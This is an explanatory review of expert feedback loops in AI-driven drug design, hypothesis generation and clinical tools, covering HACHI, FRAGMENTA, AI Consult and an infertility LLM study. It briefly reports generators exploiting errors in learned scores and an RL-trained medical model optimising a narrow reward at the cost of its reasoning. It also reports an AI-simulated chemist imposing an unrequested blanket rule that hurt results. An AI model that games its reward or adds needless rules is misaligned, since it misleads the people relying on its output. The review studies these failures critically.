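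The chemist answers with a slider. In the main example, the predictor has labelled a molecule as active against the dopamine receptor D2 (DRD2), a protein in the brain, and the chemist says how strongly she agrees, from 0 to 100%. If she sets the slider to 40%, the molecule gets the label "inactive", because 40 is below 50, and her confidence in that label is 100 − 40 = 60%. Retraining then looks for the predictor f that minimises:

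loss = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + (1/T) Σ u_t ℓ(f(x_t), h_t)

- The left-hand sum covers the N molecules in the original training set, with their known labels y_i.
- The right-hand sum covers the T molecules the chemist has judged, with her labels h_t and her confidence u_t.
- ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction.

An "inactive" label given with 60% confidence therefore has 0.6 times the influence of one given with certainty. The weighting makes sense, but a chemist who has no idea and leaves the slider at its starting position of 50% still contributes a label at half weight. A "don't know" button that discarded the molecule would be safer. The formula also averages the chemist's answers and the original training data separately, so as written, ten confident answers count about as much as all 240 molecules in the original DRD2 training set. Her answers can therefore change the predictor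 substantially, whether they are right or wrong.

### Choosing which molecules to ask about

No chemist can judge thousands of molecules, so the system uses active learning to choose a few. Nahal and colleagues compared four acquisition criteria, or rules for choosing. Random selection draws from the pool of high-scoring molecules. Greedy selection takes the molecules with the highest predicted scores, and uncertainty selection takes those with the least certain predictions. Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) takes those for which the chemist's answers should most reduce uncertainty about other promising molecules.

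A small invented example shows how they differ. The predictor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each vote "active" (1) or "inactive" (0), and the share of 1s is the predicted probability. Imagine a forest of four trees and a promising molecule, M, on which they vote 1, 1, 0, 0. The chemist can be asked about one of three other molecules:

| Molecule | Votes | Predicted probability | Uncertainty | EPIG with respect to M |
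|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| B | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A and B are equally uncertain, so uncertainty selection has no reason to prefer either. But the trees that call A active are the same ones that call M active. If the chemist says A is active, that supports those two trees and settles the question about M as well. Her answer about B would leave M exactly as uncertain as before. EPIG measures this connection:

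EPIG(x) = E[ KL( p(y, y* | x, x*) ‖ p(y | x) p(y* | x*) ) ]

y is the unknown answer for the molecule the chemist might judge, x, and y* is the answer for a promising molecule, x*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the joint probability of the two answers departs from what it would be if they were unrelated. E averages this over promising molecules, which in the experiments were the 1,000 with the highest predicted scores.

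Greedy selection would pick C, even though all the trees agree about C and the formula puts the expected gain at zero. If C is really inactive, every tree is wrong about it, and neither EPIG nor uncertainty selection will ever choose it for the chemist to review. A generator also exploits this kind of error the most, because it produces the highest scores.

### What happened with simulated experts

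To compare the rules over many runs, Nahal and colleagues replaced the chemist with a program that added random noise to the property's true value. That value came from an oracle, a calculation or model whose output they treated as fact. One task was to generate molecules with moderate lipophilicity (a tendency to dissolve in fat), starting from a predictor trained on 250 molecules. The other was to generate molecules active against DRD2, starting from 240 molecules built on only two core structures.

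All four rules brought the DRD2 predictor significantly closer to the oracle than no feedback did, and the benefit remained even when the answers were very noisy. At the highest noise level, about a quarter of the simulated expert's ratings for a molecule with no chance of being active would be above 50%.

No selection rule did best in all three experiments. On lipophilicity, EPIG clearly beat random selection, and greedy and uncertainty selection did about as well as EPIG. On DRD2 activity alone, uncertainty selection had the lowest error, and EPIG was statistically indistinguishable from random selection. In the third experiment, the molecules also had to be drug-like and avoid acting on hERG, a channel involved in heart rhythm. Random selection cut the average error by 0.131 and EPIG by 0.110, a difference that could be due to chance. Greedy and uncertainty selection cut it by about half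 as much. Random selection probably does well because the store already contains only high-scoring molecules, so even a random draw tests predictions that matter. Nahal and colleagues chose EPIG for their human trials partly because, in the DRD2-only task, it had produced molecules that were more drug-like and easier to make.

One round of corrections wasn't enough, because the predictor's error dropped after each batch of answers and then rose again as the generator moved into unfamiliar chemistry. For lipophilicity, asking for feedback every 250 steps worked best. With only 150 steps between rounds, the generator may not have had time to adapt to the last corrections, and with 500 or 1,000, the error could grow. The interval made little difference for DRD2.

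These simulations favored the method in one respect, because the simulated expert's errors were random and cancelled out over many answers. If a real chemist consistently overrates a certain ring system, more answers will only strengthen that bias in the predictor.

### Three chemists and a badly worded question

The human trials involved only three chemists, all co-authors of the paper. Each made 150 judgements, in three rounds of five batches of ten molecules. The interface showed them which parts of each molecule had influenced the prediction and which known active molecules were most similar to it. The goal was again to find drug-like molecules active against DRD2 but not hERG.

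In all three runs, the predictor's estimates for the top molecules moved closer to the oracle's than they did without feedback. In two of the three, more of the top molecules were also ones the oracle classified as active. The improvement was largest with the third chemist.

The other two chemists misunderstood what Nahal and colleagues were asking. The screen showed the question "How much would you prioritize this molecule as a DRD2 binder?", and neither chemist knew the target well. The first took this as asking how much they liked the molecule as a starting point for a drug project, and favoured molecules that were stable and easy to make. The second also did not realise that the aim was to check the predictions. Both runs produced molecules that were easier to make, so the loop worked, but towards the wrong goal. For the third chemist, the team changed the wording to ask how strongly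 they agreed with the prediction. That chemist also had more experience in medicinal chemistry, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of expertise.

Nahal and colleagues report very small p-values, one around 10⁻¹⁴⁶, but they calculated them by treating the 500 top molecules from each run as the sample. The relevant sample for judging whether chemists' feedback helps is three people.

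The DRD2 oracle used as ground truth was another random forest, trained on a much larger collection of measurements, not an assay. A predictor that moves closer to the oracle agrees more with a better-informed model of the same kind, but nobody made the new molecules to test whether either model was right. The paper also says that the approach fosters greater trust in the outcomes, but the trials did not measure trust. The chemists did report that the interface was easy to use.

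### How consistent are chemists?

When chemists' judgments are used in place of assays, it matters whether chemists agree with one another and whether each chemist is consistent. *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Choung, Vianello and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence on both. Over several months, 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis made more than 5,000 choices between pairs of molecules, picking the one they preferred. The team used pairs because ratings on a scale, which earlier studies had asked for, can depend on the reference point each person has in mind. Active learning selected the pairs in batches of 1,000.

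In two preliminary rounds, agreement between chemists was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa (which measures agreement among more than two raters) of 0.40 and 0.32. When the same chemist saw the same pair again, the average kappa was about 0.6 in both rounds. So each chemist's preferences are fairly stable, but they differ considerably between chemists.

The team trained a small neural network, now available as MolSkill, to give each molecule a score that would predict these choices. Its AUC rose from 0.60 with 1,000 choices to more than 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising when data collection ended. On choices from the preliminary rounds, which the team kept out of training, the AUC levelled off at around 0.75. The scores correlated only weakly with standard computed properties, including the most common measure of drug-likeness, so the network had learned something that existing formulas don't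 measure.

The learned score reflects what chemists like. The team had no assay results to check whether the preferred molecule in each pair was better. The score can also be exploited, like any other predictor. When Choung and colleagues used it to guide a generator, they found it useful to constrain or stop the optimisation before it pushed the score to extremes.

An older experiment, also by Novartis scientists, suggests how simple some of these preferences may be. In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues, 2012), 19 chemists sorted through about 4,000 fragments, small molecules that serve as starting points for drugs, and selected those worth pursuing. The team modeled each chemist's choices statistically and found that most appeared to rely on just one or two properties, such as size or the arrangement of rings. One chemist mainly preferred larger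 fragments, and another less polar ones. The chemists often didn't know which properties they relied on, and thought they were using more.

Kutchukian and colleagues found little agreement among chemists, and most of it was about which fragments were undesirable. This suggests that a developer who wants feedback that other chemists would agree with should ask what to rule out before asking what looks best.

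### Turning comments into objectives

A slider or a choice between two molecules doesn't record the chemist's reasons. In many projects, chemists explain their reasons to an AI engineer, who sometimes misunderstands them when rewriting the scoring function by hand. *FRAGMENTA* (Suzuki and LaBarbera, 2025) replaces the engineer with a group of language-model agents. One agent rates each comment for clarity and novelty. "Increase logP to 3.0" rates higher for clarity than "make it better" because it names a property and a value. If a comment is too vague, a second agent asks the chemist questions. Other agents then store the clarified point in a knowledge base and code a new scoring function, which the generator uses in the next round.

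The team used the system for seven months in an academic laboratory searching for cancer drugs, with two medicinal chemists and 104 molecules already known to be active. When the chemists worked with the agents, the generator produced 13 molecules with a good docking score, a simulated measure of how well a molecule fits its target, compared with 7 when they worked with a human engineer. A collaborating chemist who reviewed the results blind also ranked the agents' set as the most promising.

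The difference between 13 and 7 is less impressive than the paper's "86% improvement" suggests. If each set held 100 molecules, as in the team's benchmark tests, chance could easily produce a difference that large. Suzuki and LaBarbera acknowledge that docking scores are only a proxy for how strongly a molecule binds. A version in which a language model replaced the chemists, drawing on their earlier comments, found 11.

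The benchmark tests show more about when written feedback helps. The team ran six rounds of feedback on each of three proteins, using a language model in place of a chemist, and measured the percentage of generated molecules with good docking scores.

| Target protein | No feedback | Written comments | Accept or reject only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAK1 (a kinase) | 27.8% | 32.2% | 30.0% |
| CXCR4 (a cell-surface receptor) | 26.4% | 28.4% | 25.2% |
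| MCR (a nuclear receptor) | 18.0% | 18.4% | 21.2% |

With only five runs per condition, most of these differences are within the margin of error, but the failure on MCR is instructive. In one run, the rate reached 27% in the third round and fell to 14% by the sixth. The artificial chemist had gradually added general rules for making pills that the body absorbs well, including a ban on electrically charged molecules, but about 40% of the known active molecules for this target carry a charge. Feedback that only accepted or rejected molecules avoided the problem because it rewarded similarity to accepted molecules, including charged ones. As with FD-SCoPE's answers on anti-VEGF drugs, the problem came from applying a rule where it did not hold.

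### Letting the chemist steer the search

GEMS, the tool that Robinson and colleagues built at ETH Zürich, lets chemists intervene in the genetic algorithm. Between generations, they can delete molecules, choose which ones to cross, redraw a structure by hand or change how much each property counts. For example, if the population fills with molecules that break down too slowly in the environment, the chemist can raise the weight on biodegradability without restarting.

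Robinson and colleagues compared a run steered by an expert with the unsteered run whose molecules had filled up with hydroxyl groups. Both runs began with the same molecules and scoring formula. The unsteered run ended with higher scores by the original formula, as expected, because the expert had changed the formula during the steered run. But a separate program that plans chemical syntheses found routes to 65 of the expert's top 100 candidates, compared with 32 of the unsteered run's. The expert's set also contained 20 different core structures, compared with 3 in the unsteered set.

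The synthesis result is the more convincing one because neither run had optimised for that program's output. But it comes from only one run of each kind, and the two runs stopped at different points. Three environmental scientists who compared the two sets blind slightly preferred the expert's, but said they were very unsure because so little experimental data exists on similar compounds. Two other scientists tried the tool and rated its usefulness 4.5 out of 5, but had trouble understanding the genetic algorithm.

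GEMS also doesn't learn from users' actions. A chemist who deletes one kind of molecule in a project will have to delete it again in the next, unless she excludes it in the settings. Robinson and colleagues plan to train a preference model on these actions. That would spare users the repetition, but the search could again exploit errors in a learned score.

Other developers have removed the chemist altogether. *MADDIE* (Liu, Averly and colleagues, 2026) describes five language-model agents that find, improve and evaluate molecules for 50 protein targets. The system easily outperformed earlier automated ones, but the comparison used computed properties such as docking scores and predicted toxicity. A search can score well on such measures and still miss problems a chemist would notice, so they can't show whether leaving out the chemist made the molecules worse.

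### Do expert ratings predict experiments?

None of these molecule-design projects reported making a new molecule and testing it. AI systems that propose hypotheses have come closer to laboratory testing. In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two such systems: Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse. According to Nature Asia, both teams stress that a scientist would always be part of the process.

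In *AI Co-Scientist, an Agent That Generates Research Hypotheses, Aiding Drug Discovery*, DeepLearning.AI describes how experts chose which of Co-Scientist's proposals to test. For acute myeloid leukaemia, Google's researchers showed experts the system's 30 top-ranked ideas for reusing existing drugs. The experts picked five, and three of those killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. For liver fibrosis, experts picked three of 15 ideas, and two of the drugs significantly reduced fibrosis without harming cells in general.

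Five successes out of eight is encouraging, but with so few tests, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 24% to 91%. Judging whether the experts' choices helped would also require results for the 37 proposals they passed over. If those would have worked just as often, the success was due to the system's own ranking rather than the experts' choices. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) also notes that the hypotheses were mostly straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that", so success here may not carry over to less obvious ideas.

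Many evaluations only collect expert ratings. In *BioDisco* (2025), nine experts in immunology and cardiovascular medicine compared a system's first hypotheses with versions it had refined over several rounds, and rated the refined ones as more novel. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), experts rated 88% of a system's hypotheses about persuasion as moderately or strongly novel and recommended pursuing 76% of them. They rated their own certainty at 4.3 out of 5 on average. Ratings like these show that a system can produce ideas experts find interesting, but the ideas may still be false.

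By contrast, *When AI Does Science* (2025) tried to disprove an AI system's claims. The study audited three hypotheses in radiation biology from KOSMOS, an autonomous AI scientist, using null models and randomly chosen genes to see how strong a result could arise by chance. Two of the three failed. According to the study, readers can't tell whether a paper's numbers are true from how coherent it looks.

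The most direct test of expert ratings comes from outside biomedicine. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out research ideas about language models that reviewers had already rated. An AI system had written 24 of the ideas, and human researchers had written 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. The correlations in this table show how well an idea's score before the experiments predicted its score afterwards.

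| Score (1–10) | AI ideas, before and after | Correlation | Human ideas, before and after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8, 4.7 | −0.02 | 4.9, 4.9 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.7, 3.9 | −0.32 | 4.4, 4.5 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0, 4.1 | 0.17 | 4.8, 4.8 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 5.4, 3.4 | −0.09 | 4.6, 4.0 | 0.16 |

Before the experiments, reviewers rated the AI ideas higher on every measure. Afterwards, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, although these differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

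The correlations matter more for a feedback loop. The effectiveness rating, in which experts judge whether the proposed method would beat existing ones, is the closest to a prediction of an experiment's result. Its correlations were 0.17 and 0.02. The samples are small, and the true correlation for the AI ideas could plausibly lie between about −0.25 and 0.54. The study gives no sign that expert ratings help in choosing between ideas, but it doesn't prove that they are worthless.

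The reviewers' comments help explain this. Before the experiments, they often assumed the method would work and rated how interesting that would be. "This is pretty hard to predict," one wrote. Afterwards they noticed weak comparisons, high computing costs and no improvement over simple methods. In six of the AI projects, the researchers had also replaced a proposed human-rater study with an automatic one to save time and money, but leaving out those projects didn't change the conclusions.

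This result may not hold in other fields, because all the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models, where outcomes may be harder to predict than in medicinal chemistry. The AI ideas also came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model now far behind the best ones, so their drop in score is weak evidence of what current systems would propose. The reviewers' difficulty in predicting results is less likely to have changed.

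*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 6,749 scientists rated AI hypotheses based on the questions in their own recent preprints. The more a hypothesis resembled their own, the more willing they were to adopt it. They judged similar hypotheses less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and perceived truth counted more than twice as much as novelty in their willingness to adopt a hypothesis. This preference may partly reflect knowledge rather than vanity, because scientists usually have data supporting their own hypotheses. The study did not test any of the AI hypotheses, so it could not separate these explanations.

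Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model on the ratings. In biology, it predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability of being true and 62% for feasibility. The best existing reward model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. For comparison, two conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time.

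If a developer used such a reward model to make a hypothesis generator favour ideas that scientists are willing to adopt, the generator would probably propose more hypotheses that the raters could have written themselves. It might also neglect null hypotheses, which say that two things are unrelated. All 26 AI systems that Bao and colleagues tested already proposed these less often than human scientists did.

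Experimental results make a better training signal where they are available. Robin takes a step in this direction. Clinlabint reports that one of its agents interprets laboratory data and proposes the next experiments, so the loop can respond to how cells behaved as well as to what experts expected. Si and colleagues suggest feeding the outcomes of finished projects back into idea generators. Experts would still be needed to judge the many proposals that no laboratory has time to test, so it is important to know how good their choices are.

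A laboratory can find out whether its experts select the proposals most likely to work by testing a random sample of the ones they reject alongside the ones they select. The sample has to be fairly large. If 60% of the selected proposals worked and 30% of the rejected ones did, the laboratory would need to test about 42 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Co-Scientist's two drug searches tested eight proposals in total.

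## How does iterative feedback work in clinical practice, and what has it achieved?

Unlike a laboratory, which can test the molecules its chemists rejected, a hospital can't give patients the treatments their doctors rejected to see whether the doctors were right. Researchers who study feedback loops in medicine therefore rely on other measures. The easiest to collect is the model's score, such as how closely its outline of a tumour matches an expert's. Whether the system improves clinicians' decisions is harder to measure, and whether it improves patients' health is hardest.

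A model can score better without improving clinicians' decisions, and better decisions don't always improve patients' outcomes. A surgeon may operate the same way whichever outline she sees, and a patient with a cold will usually recover whether or not the prescription was right. Nearly all the results for imaging and risk prediction concern model scores. The best evidence on decisions and patients comes from two large studies at a network of clinics in Kenya, which compared clinicians with and without an AI tool shaped partly by clinicians' feedback.

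### Outlining organs and tumours on scans

To train a model that outlines organs or tumours, developers need scans that experts have outlined, often slice by slice. Tracing is slow, so many teams use a loop in which experts outline a few scans by hand and developers train a first model on them. The model then drafts outlines for the next batch, the experts correct the drafts, and the developers retrain the model on all the scans finished so far.

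*AMPLIFAI* (2026) used these steps to build a dataset of liver CT scans with five radiologists and a radiology resident from the University of Maryland. The annotators outlined the first five cases by hand. The developers trained a completely new model at 5, 20, 100 and 200 finished cases, and each model drafted the outlines for the next cases. The annotators did not know which version had produced a draft, or that anyone was retraining the model. This was a sensible precaution, because a radiologist who knows that a draft comes from a later version may check it less carefully.

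Most imaging studies measure accuracy with the Dice score, which compares the area A that the model marked with the area B that the expert marked:

Dice = 2 × (area in both A and B) / (area of A + area of B)

If two outlines each contain 100 pixels and share 95 of them, the score is 190/200, or 0.95. A score of 1 means the outlines are identical.

*HQColon* (2025) tracked this score against the time spent on corrections. To outline the fluid-filled parts of the colon on CT scans, the team used RootPainter, which trains a model while a person corrects its outlines. Over 215 minutes, the team checked 1,134 images and marked corrections on 390 of them. Most of the improvement came in the first 80 minutes, and the running Dice score passed 0.95 by image 210. Later images brought diminishing returns, and the team stopped once the outlines looked satisfactory. RootPainter normally calculates the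 running score by comparing the model's outline with the annotator's corrected version. If it did so here, any error the annotator missed would have counted as agreement.

The time such a loop saves is harder to establish. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a study of a three-dimensional version of RootPainter in which one physician outlined 933 hearts on CT scans. The last ten took an average of 122 seconds each with the model's help, compared with 421 seconds by hand. At that rate, the model would save about 77 hours over 933 hearts, although it presumably saved less time on the early ones, when it had less training. The timings also exclude pauses of 20 seconds or more, so they may miss some of the time the physician spent thinking. For 20 hearts outlined both ways, the two outlines had an average Dice score of 0.952.

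Claims of larger time savings often depend on comparison with a slow method. In *Artificial intelligence-supported segmentation of cardiac anatomy in open-heart surgery videos*, a surgeon took nearly three minutes per frame to trace nine frames by hand. With a tool that carries an outline forward from frame to frame, the team labelled 27,461 frames in about 30 hours, or 4 seconds each. Tracing them by hand would have taken more than 1,200 hours. But few people would trace thousands of nearly identical frames from scratch, and the paper calls the comparison illustrative.

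*IMVS* (2026) presents a tool that adapts to corrections within a session. It includes a fairer manual baseline than tracing from scratch, in which an annotator copies the outline from one slice to the next and edits it. Copying and editing cut manual time by about 35% on all eight datasets. On one set of abdominal CT scans, tracing from scratch took 44.8 minutes, copying and editing took 28.8, and f-BRS, an existing interactive method, took 7.2. The interactive method was therefore about six times as fast as tracing from scratch, but four times as fast as a proficient annotator who copies and edits.

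Some of these savings come from sources other than retraining. Sporring distinguishes corrections that fix the current outline from corrections that train the model for later patients. In the surgery videos, the speedup came largely from carrying outlines forward. The review also cites a timed study by Dendukuri and colleagues, in which annotators of surgical videos worked faster with SAM2, a general-purpose model that people guide with clicks, than with repeated retraining.

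Direct comparisons of training methods give mixed results. In one experiment with RootPainter, two annotators spent as much time correcting a model's outlines as labelling images in full. Measurements from the model trained on corrections explained 80% of the variation in held-out data, compared with 75% for the model trained on full labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit was clearer with the microscopy tool Cellpose 2.0. When it retrained after every image, one annotator had to draw 167 cells by hand in one category and 158 in another, compared with 663 and 897 when labelling everything first. Part of that benefit came from starting with a pretrained model.

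The choice of test cases also affects how far an accuracy figure can be trusted. *A Pre-Trained Model Customization Framework for Accelerated PET/MR Segmentation of Abdominal Fat* describes three versions of a model, trained on 59, 157 and 328 scans. The team tested all three on the same ten patients, whose scans an independent expert had outlined by hand. *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks for Tumors* used corrected AI drafts for the training scans only. Two experienced radiologists outlined the test scans from scratch. A reviewer who starts from a draft may leave some of its errors in place, and the model would then score higher for repeating them.

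*Hybrid intelligence in medical image segmentation* describes a more selective loop, in which clinicians corrected the outlines on chest X-rays only when they fell below set standards, such as a Dice score of 0.94. After one retraining, the examples of improved cases show small gains, such as from 0.842 to 0.850. The selection rule would be hard to use in a clinic, because calculating a Dice score for a new patient requires already having the correct outline.

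Sometimes the human labels need correcting. In *Learning precise segmentation of neurofibrillary tangles from rapid manual point annotations*, a trainee labelled tangles (protein clumps, associated with Alzheimer's disease, that form inside brain cells). An expert then reviewed every apparent false alarm from the first model and found 280 real tangles that the trainee had missed, adding about 19% to the number of labels. After retraining, performance rose by about 8% from a low F1 score of 0.49, with wide margins of error. Some of that rise may reflect more accurate test labels rather than a better model.

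These projects mainly aimed to build datasets and annotation tools, so their results are about model scores and annotators' time. A small improvement in an outline could matter when radiotherapists aim a beam near the spinal cord, but a separate study would have to test that.

### Revising risk predictors with HACHI

Doctors often estimate risk with short scores they can work out at the bedside. The PECARN rule, for example, helps them decide which children need a CT scan after a head injury, using signs such as loss of consciousness. Clinical notes contain far more candidate predictors than a team could test by hand. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), later published in *npj Digital Medicine*, introduced HACHI, a system that divides the work of choosing predictors between a language model and a clinical team.

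HACHI has an inner loop that runs without people. A language model extracts key phrases from each patient's notes, and a statistical model finds which phrases are associated with the outcome. The language model uses these to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness, and answers each question for every patient. The system then swaps a new question into the score if it improves predictions on patients set aside for validation. The score itself is a simple equation:

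log(odds of the outcome) = b₀ + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + b_k c_k

Each c is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if no, and each b is a weight fitted to the data. In the final kidney model, chronic kidney disease has a weight of 1.05, which multiplies the odds by e^1.05, or about 2.9. Minimally invasive surgery has a weight of −0.74, which roughly halves the odds.

Experts give feedback in the outer loop. After each run, the team looks at the chosen questions, the language model's answers and the patients whose outcomes the score got wrong. It then changes the instructions, the data or the selection method and runs the system again. At the University of California, San Francisco, one team used HACHI to predict brain injury in children with head trauma, and another used it to predict acute kidney injury after general surgery. On each team, one clinician worked with data scientists and an analyst.

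| Round | What the team had noticed | What it changed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain injury, 1 | – | Default instructions | 0.92 |
| Brain injury, 2 | One predictor reflected how notes were written, and another gave away the diagnosis | Reworded the questions and removed patients who already had a scan result or diagnosis | 0.90 |
| Brain injury, 3 | A normal score on a test of consciousness appeared to raise the risk | Required each predictor to point in the medically expected direction | 0.90 |
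| Brain injury, 4 | The model did much worse at one of the two hospitals | Gave the two hospitals equal weight | 0.91 |
| Kidney injury, 1 | – | Default instructions | 0.60 |
| Kidney injury, 2 | The predictors were too broad and ignored the type of operation | Asked for specific predictors, including surgical ones, and supplied the clinician's examples | 0.70 |
| Kidney injury, 3 | Definitions were vague and medications were missing | Required precise definitions with examples and suggested medications | 0.73 |

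The brain injury model with the highest AUC was the least useful. It was supposed to help doctors decide whether to order a scan, but one of its predictors was "brain bleed", which doctors usually learn about only from that scan. The team found that many patients had arrived from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes. Removing these patients lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.90, so automatically selecting the version with the highest AUC would have kept the flawed one.

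The fourth round took place for a similar reason. The overall AUC was 0.90, but it was 0.93 at the Oakland hospital and 0.71 at Mission Bay, which had supplied only a quarter of the patients. Reweighting raised the Mission Bay figure to 0.80 and left Oakland's unchanged.

The final models also did better than existing scores. On the same children's notes, PECARN had an AUC of 0.75, and a model built from a one-off list of predictors, drawn from earlier research and the medical AI tool OpenEvidence, reached 0.88. For kidney injury, an established score had an AUC of about 0.65, and a one-off list of 30 predictors reached 0.70. PECARN's designers wanted it to miss as few injuries as possible, so AUC is not the fairest test of it, but HACHI's model also gave fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity.

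These comparisons probably favor HACHI somewhat. The interface showed the team how the model performed on its test set after each round, so the team's choices could gradually adapt to those patients. A second set of surgical patients, from April to December 2024, provides a cleaner test. In this set, the kidney models from the three rounds had AUCs of 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76, compared with 0.67 for both alternatives. The second round still improved the model, but the third did not. More precise definitions may still help two doctors give the same answer about the same patient, which the AUC doesn't measure.

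It is less clear that the gains required several rounds. Most of the kidney model's improvement followed an instruction to consider the operation as well as the patient, which an anaesthetist could have included at the start. Feng and colleagues argue that teams often don't know what to ask for until they have seen a first attempt. The leaked diagnoses support this, since the team looked into the transferred patients only after seeing a suspicious predictor. *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026) reports that clinicians gave feedback well beyond what HACHI's developers had expected, but leaves open how often to involve clinicians. It would be useful to compare HACHI with a version in which another language model reviews each round.

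Each team spent one to two hours per round, and ICT&health's *AI and clinicians team up to build better prediction tools* (2026) reports a combined effort of under eight hours. All the results come from past records at one academic centre. Both datasets contain a much higher proportion of injuries than a clinic would see. Half of the surgical patients had kidney injury, compared with 2–25% in practice, so developers would need to recalibrate the predicted risks before using them. Nobody has yet tested whether doctors who use these scores order fewer unnecessary scans or prevent more kidney injuries.

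### When physicians and automatic scores disagree

In HACHI, experts found faults that had raised the model's score. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* tested what happens when training optimises a score directly. The team used 8,201 patient records from a hospital at Sichuan University in China. It trained a medical language model with 8 billion parameters to identify the type of infertility and its likely causes. The model also had to choose a drug protocol to stimulate the ovaries, a starting dose and a technique such as in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and explain its reasoning.

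The first version learned by supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The team then trained it further with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that ClinAlign used with rubrics. Here the score rewarded agreement with the decisions that the treating physicians had recorded:

reward = 0.2 r_type + 0.3 r_technique + 0.3 r_protocol + 0.2 r_dose

Each r is 1 for a match, and a dose within 25 units of the physician's counts as a match. For one that is further off but within 50 units, r is 0.5. The formula does not reward the explanation.

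The team compared both versions of the model with the recorded decisions. It also asked specialists to choose the best of three answers for each of 100 cases, without knowing where each answer came from. One answer came from each version, and the third was based on the original physician's plan.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technique matches the recorded one | 73.8% | 76.5% |
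| Protocol matches the recorded one | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| Average accuracy for type, technique and protocol | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| Specialists' rating of the reasoning (1–5) | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Specialists' rating of the plan's feasibility (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Irrelevant or fabricated content | 18.6% | 15.0% |
| Chosen as the best of the three answers | 51.2% | 26.2% |

Most of these differences are small. Average accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point, and the two ratings fell by about a tenth of a point, which was barely statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The specialists' overall choices differed much more. They picked the earlier version about twice as often as the later one, and the original physician's plan in only 22.7% of cases.

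According to the study, the specialists noticed that the later model often reached a correct answer without the step-by-step justification they expected. Its treatment plans were also sometimes less practical as a whole, even when an individual choice was right. The automatic scores could not capture either problem because they checked each decision separately and did not assess the reasoning. The study names the reward formula as a likely cause, but it did not test this by training a version that was also rewarded for good reasoning.

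The automatic score also counted every stimulation protocol except the recorded one as wrong, although several can suit the same patient. Its "accuracy" measured agreement with the original plans, but the specialists usually preferred a model's answer to those plans.

Breaking the results down by treatment would have revealed some of the damage without involving physicians. The F1 score for standard ICSI, in which a laboratory injects a single sperm into an egg, fell from 60.1% to 54.2%, although the average across all decisions rose and performance on some rarer treatments improved a great deal.

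A version trained by direct preference optimization failed more obviously. The share of its diagnoses that included at least one recorded cause fell from 87% to 41%. The paper attributes the drop to long stretches of similar text in the preferred and rejected answers, which dilute the difference between them. The way the team built the pairs may also have contributed. They always marked the recorded answer as preferred and the model's as rejected, apparently even in 300 cases where the model had chosen the right technique and protocol.

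The specialists' preferences can also be mistaken, and they favoured the model that produced more irrelevant or fabricated content. A language model had written the explanations used in training, guided by six cases that two experts had prepared, so the earlier version was imitating another model's account of how physicians reason. The specialists may have responded partly to its fluency. The study did not follow any patients treated according to the models' plans, so it can't show which version would have led to more pregnancies. Si and colleagues' experiment with research ideas showed that expert ratings can be a poor guide to what works.

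### An alert system that clinicians helped to redesign

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends an officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which checks them for likely mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed the tool with its clinicians and what happened when half of them used it.

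The first version, in February 2024, ran only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. The second version runs automatically. A green tick means it found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer may open. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can then ignore the advice.

Many changes came from watching how clinicians worked. Penda first planned to check the notes when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse, so Penda moved the check to the moment an officer finishes a section of the notes. Early versions showed nothing when there was no problem, and officers waited in case an alert was coming, so Penda added the green tick. After the launch, observers in the clinics found that responses had slowed because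 so many people were using the tool at once, and engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

Clinicians' comments also helped Penda decide which problems should trigger an alert. The tool had been raising too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories. These gaps were often real, but officers would have had to change how they worked drastically to fill them all, so Penda relaxed the standard. It kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because officers need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. It also stopped the tool from recommending tests that the clinics didn't offer.

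Penda made these changes through software and written instructions, without retraining GPT-4o. The tool became more acceptable to its users. The share of rated responses that officers gave a thumbs-down fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% later. However, officers rated only one response in eight, and their ratings show whether they liked the advice but don't measure whether it was right.

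### Fewer errors, but no clear change in patients' health

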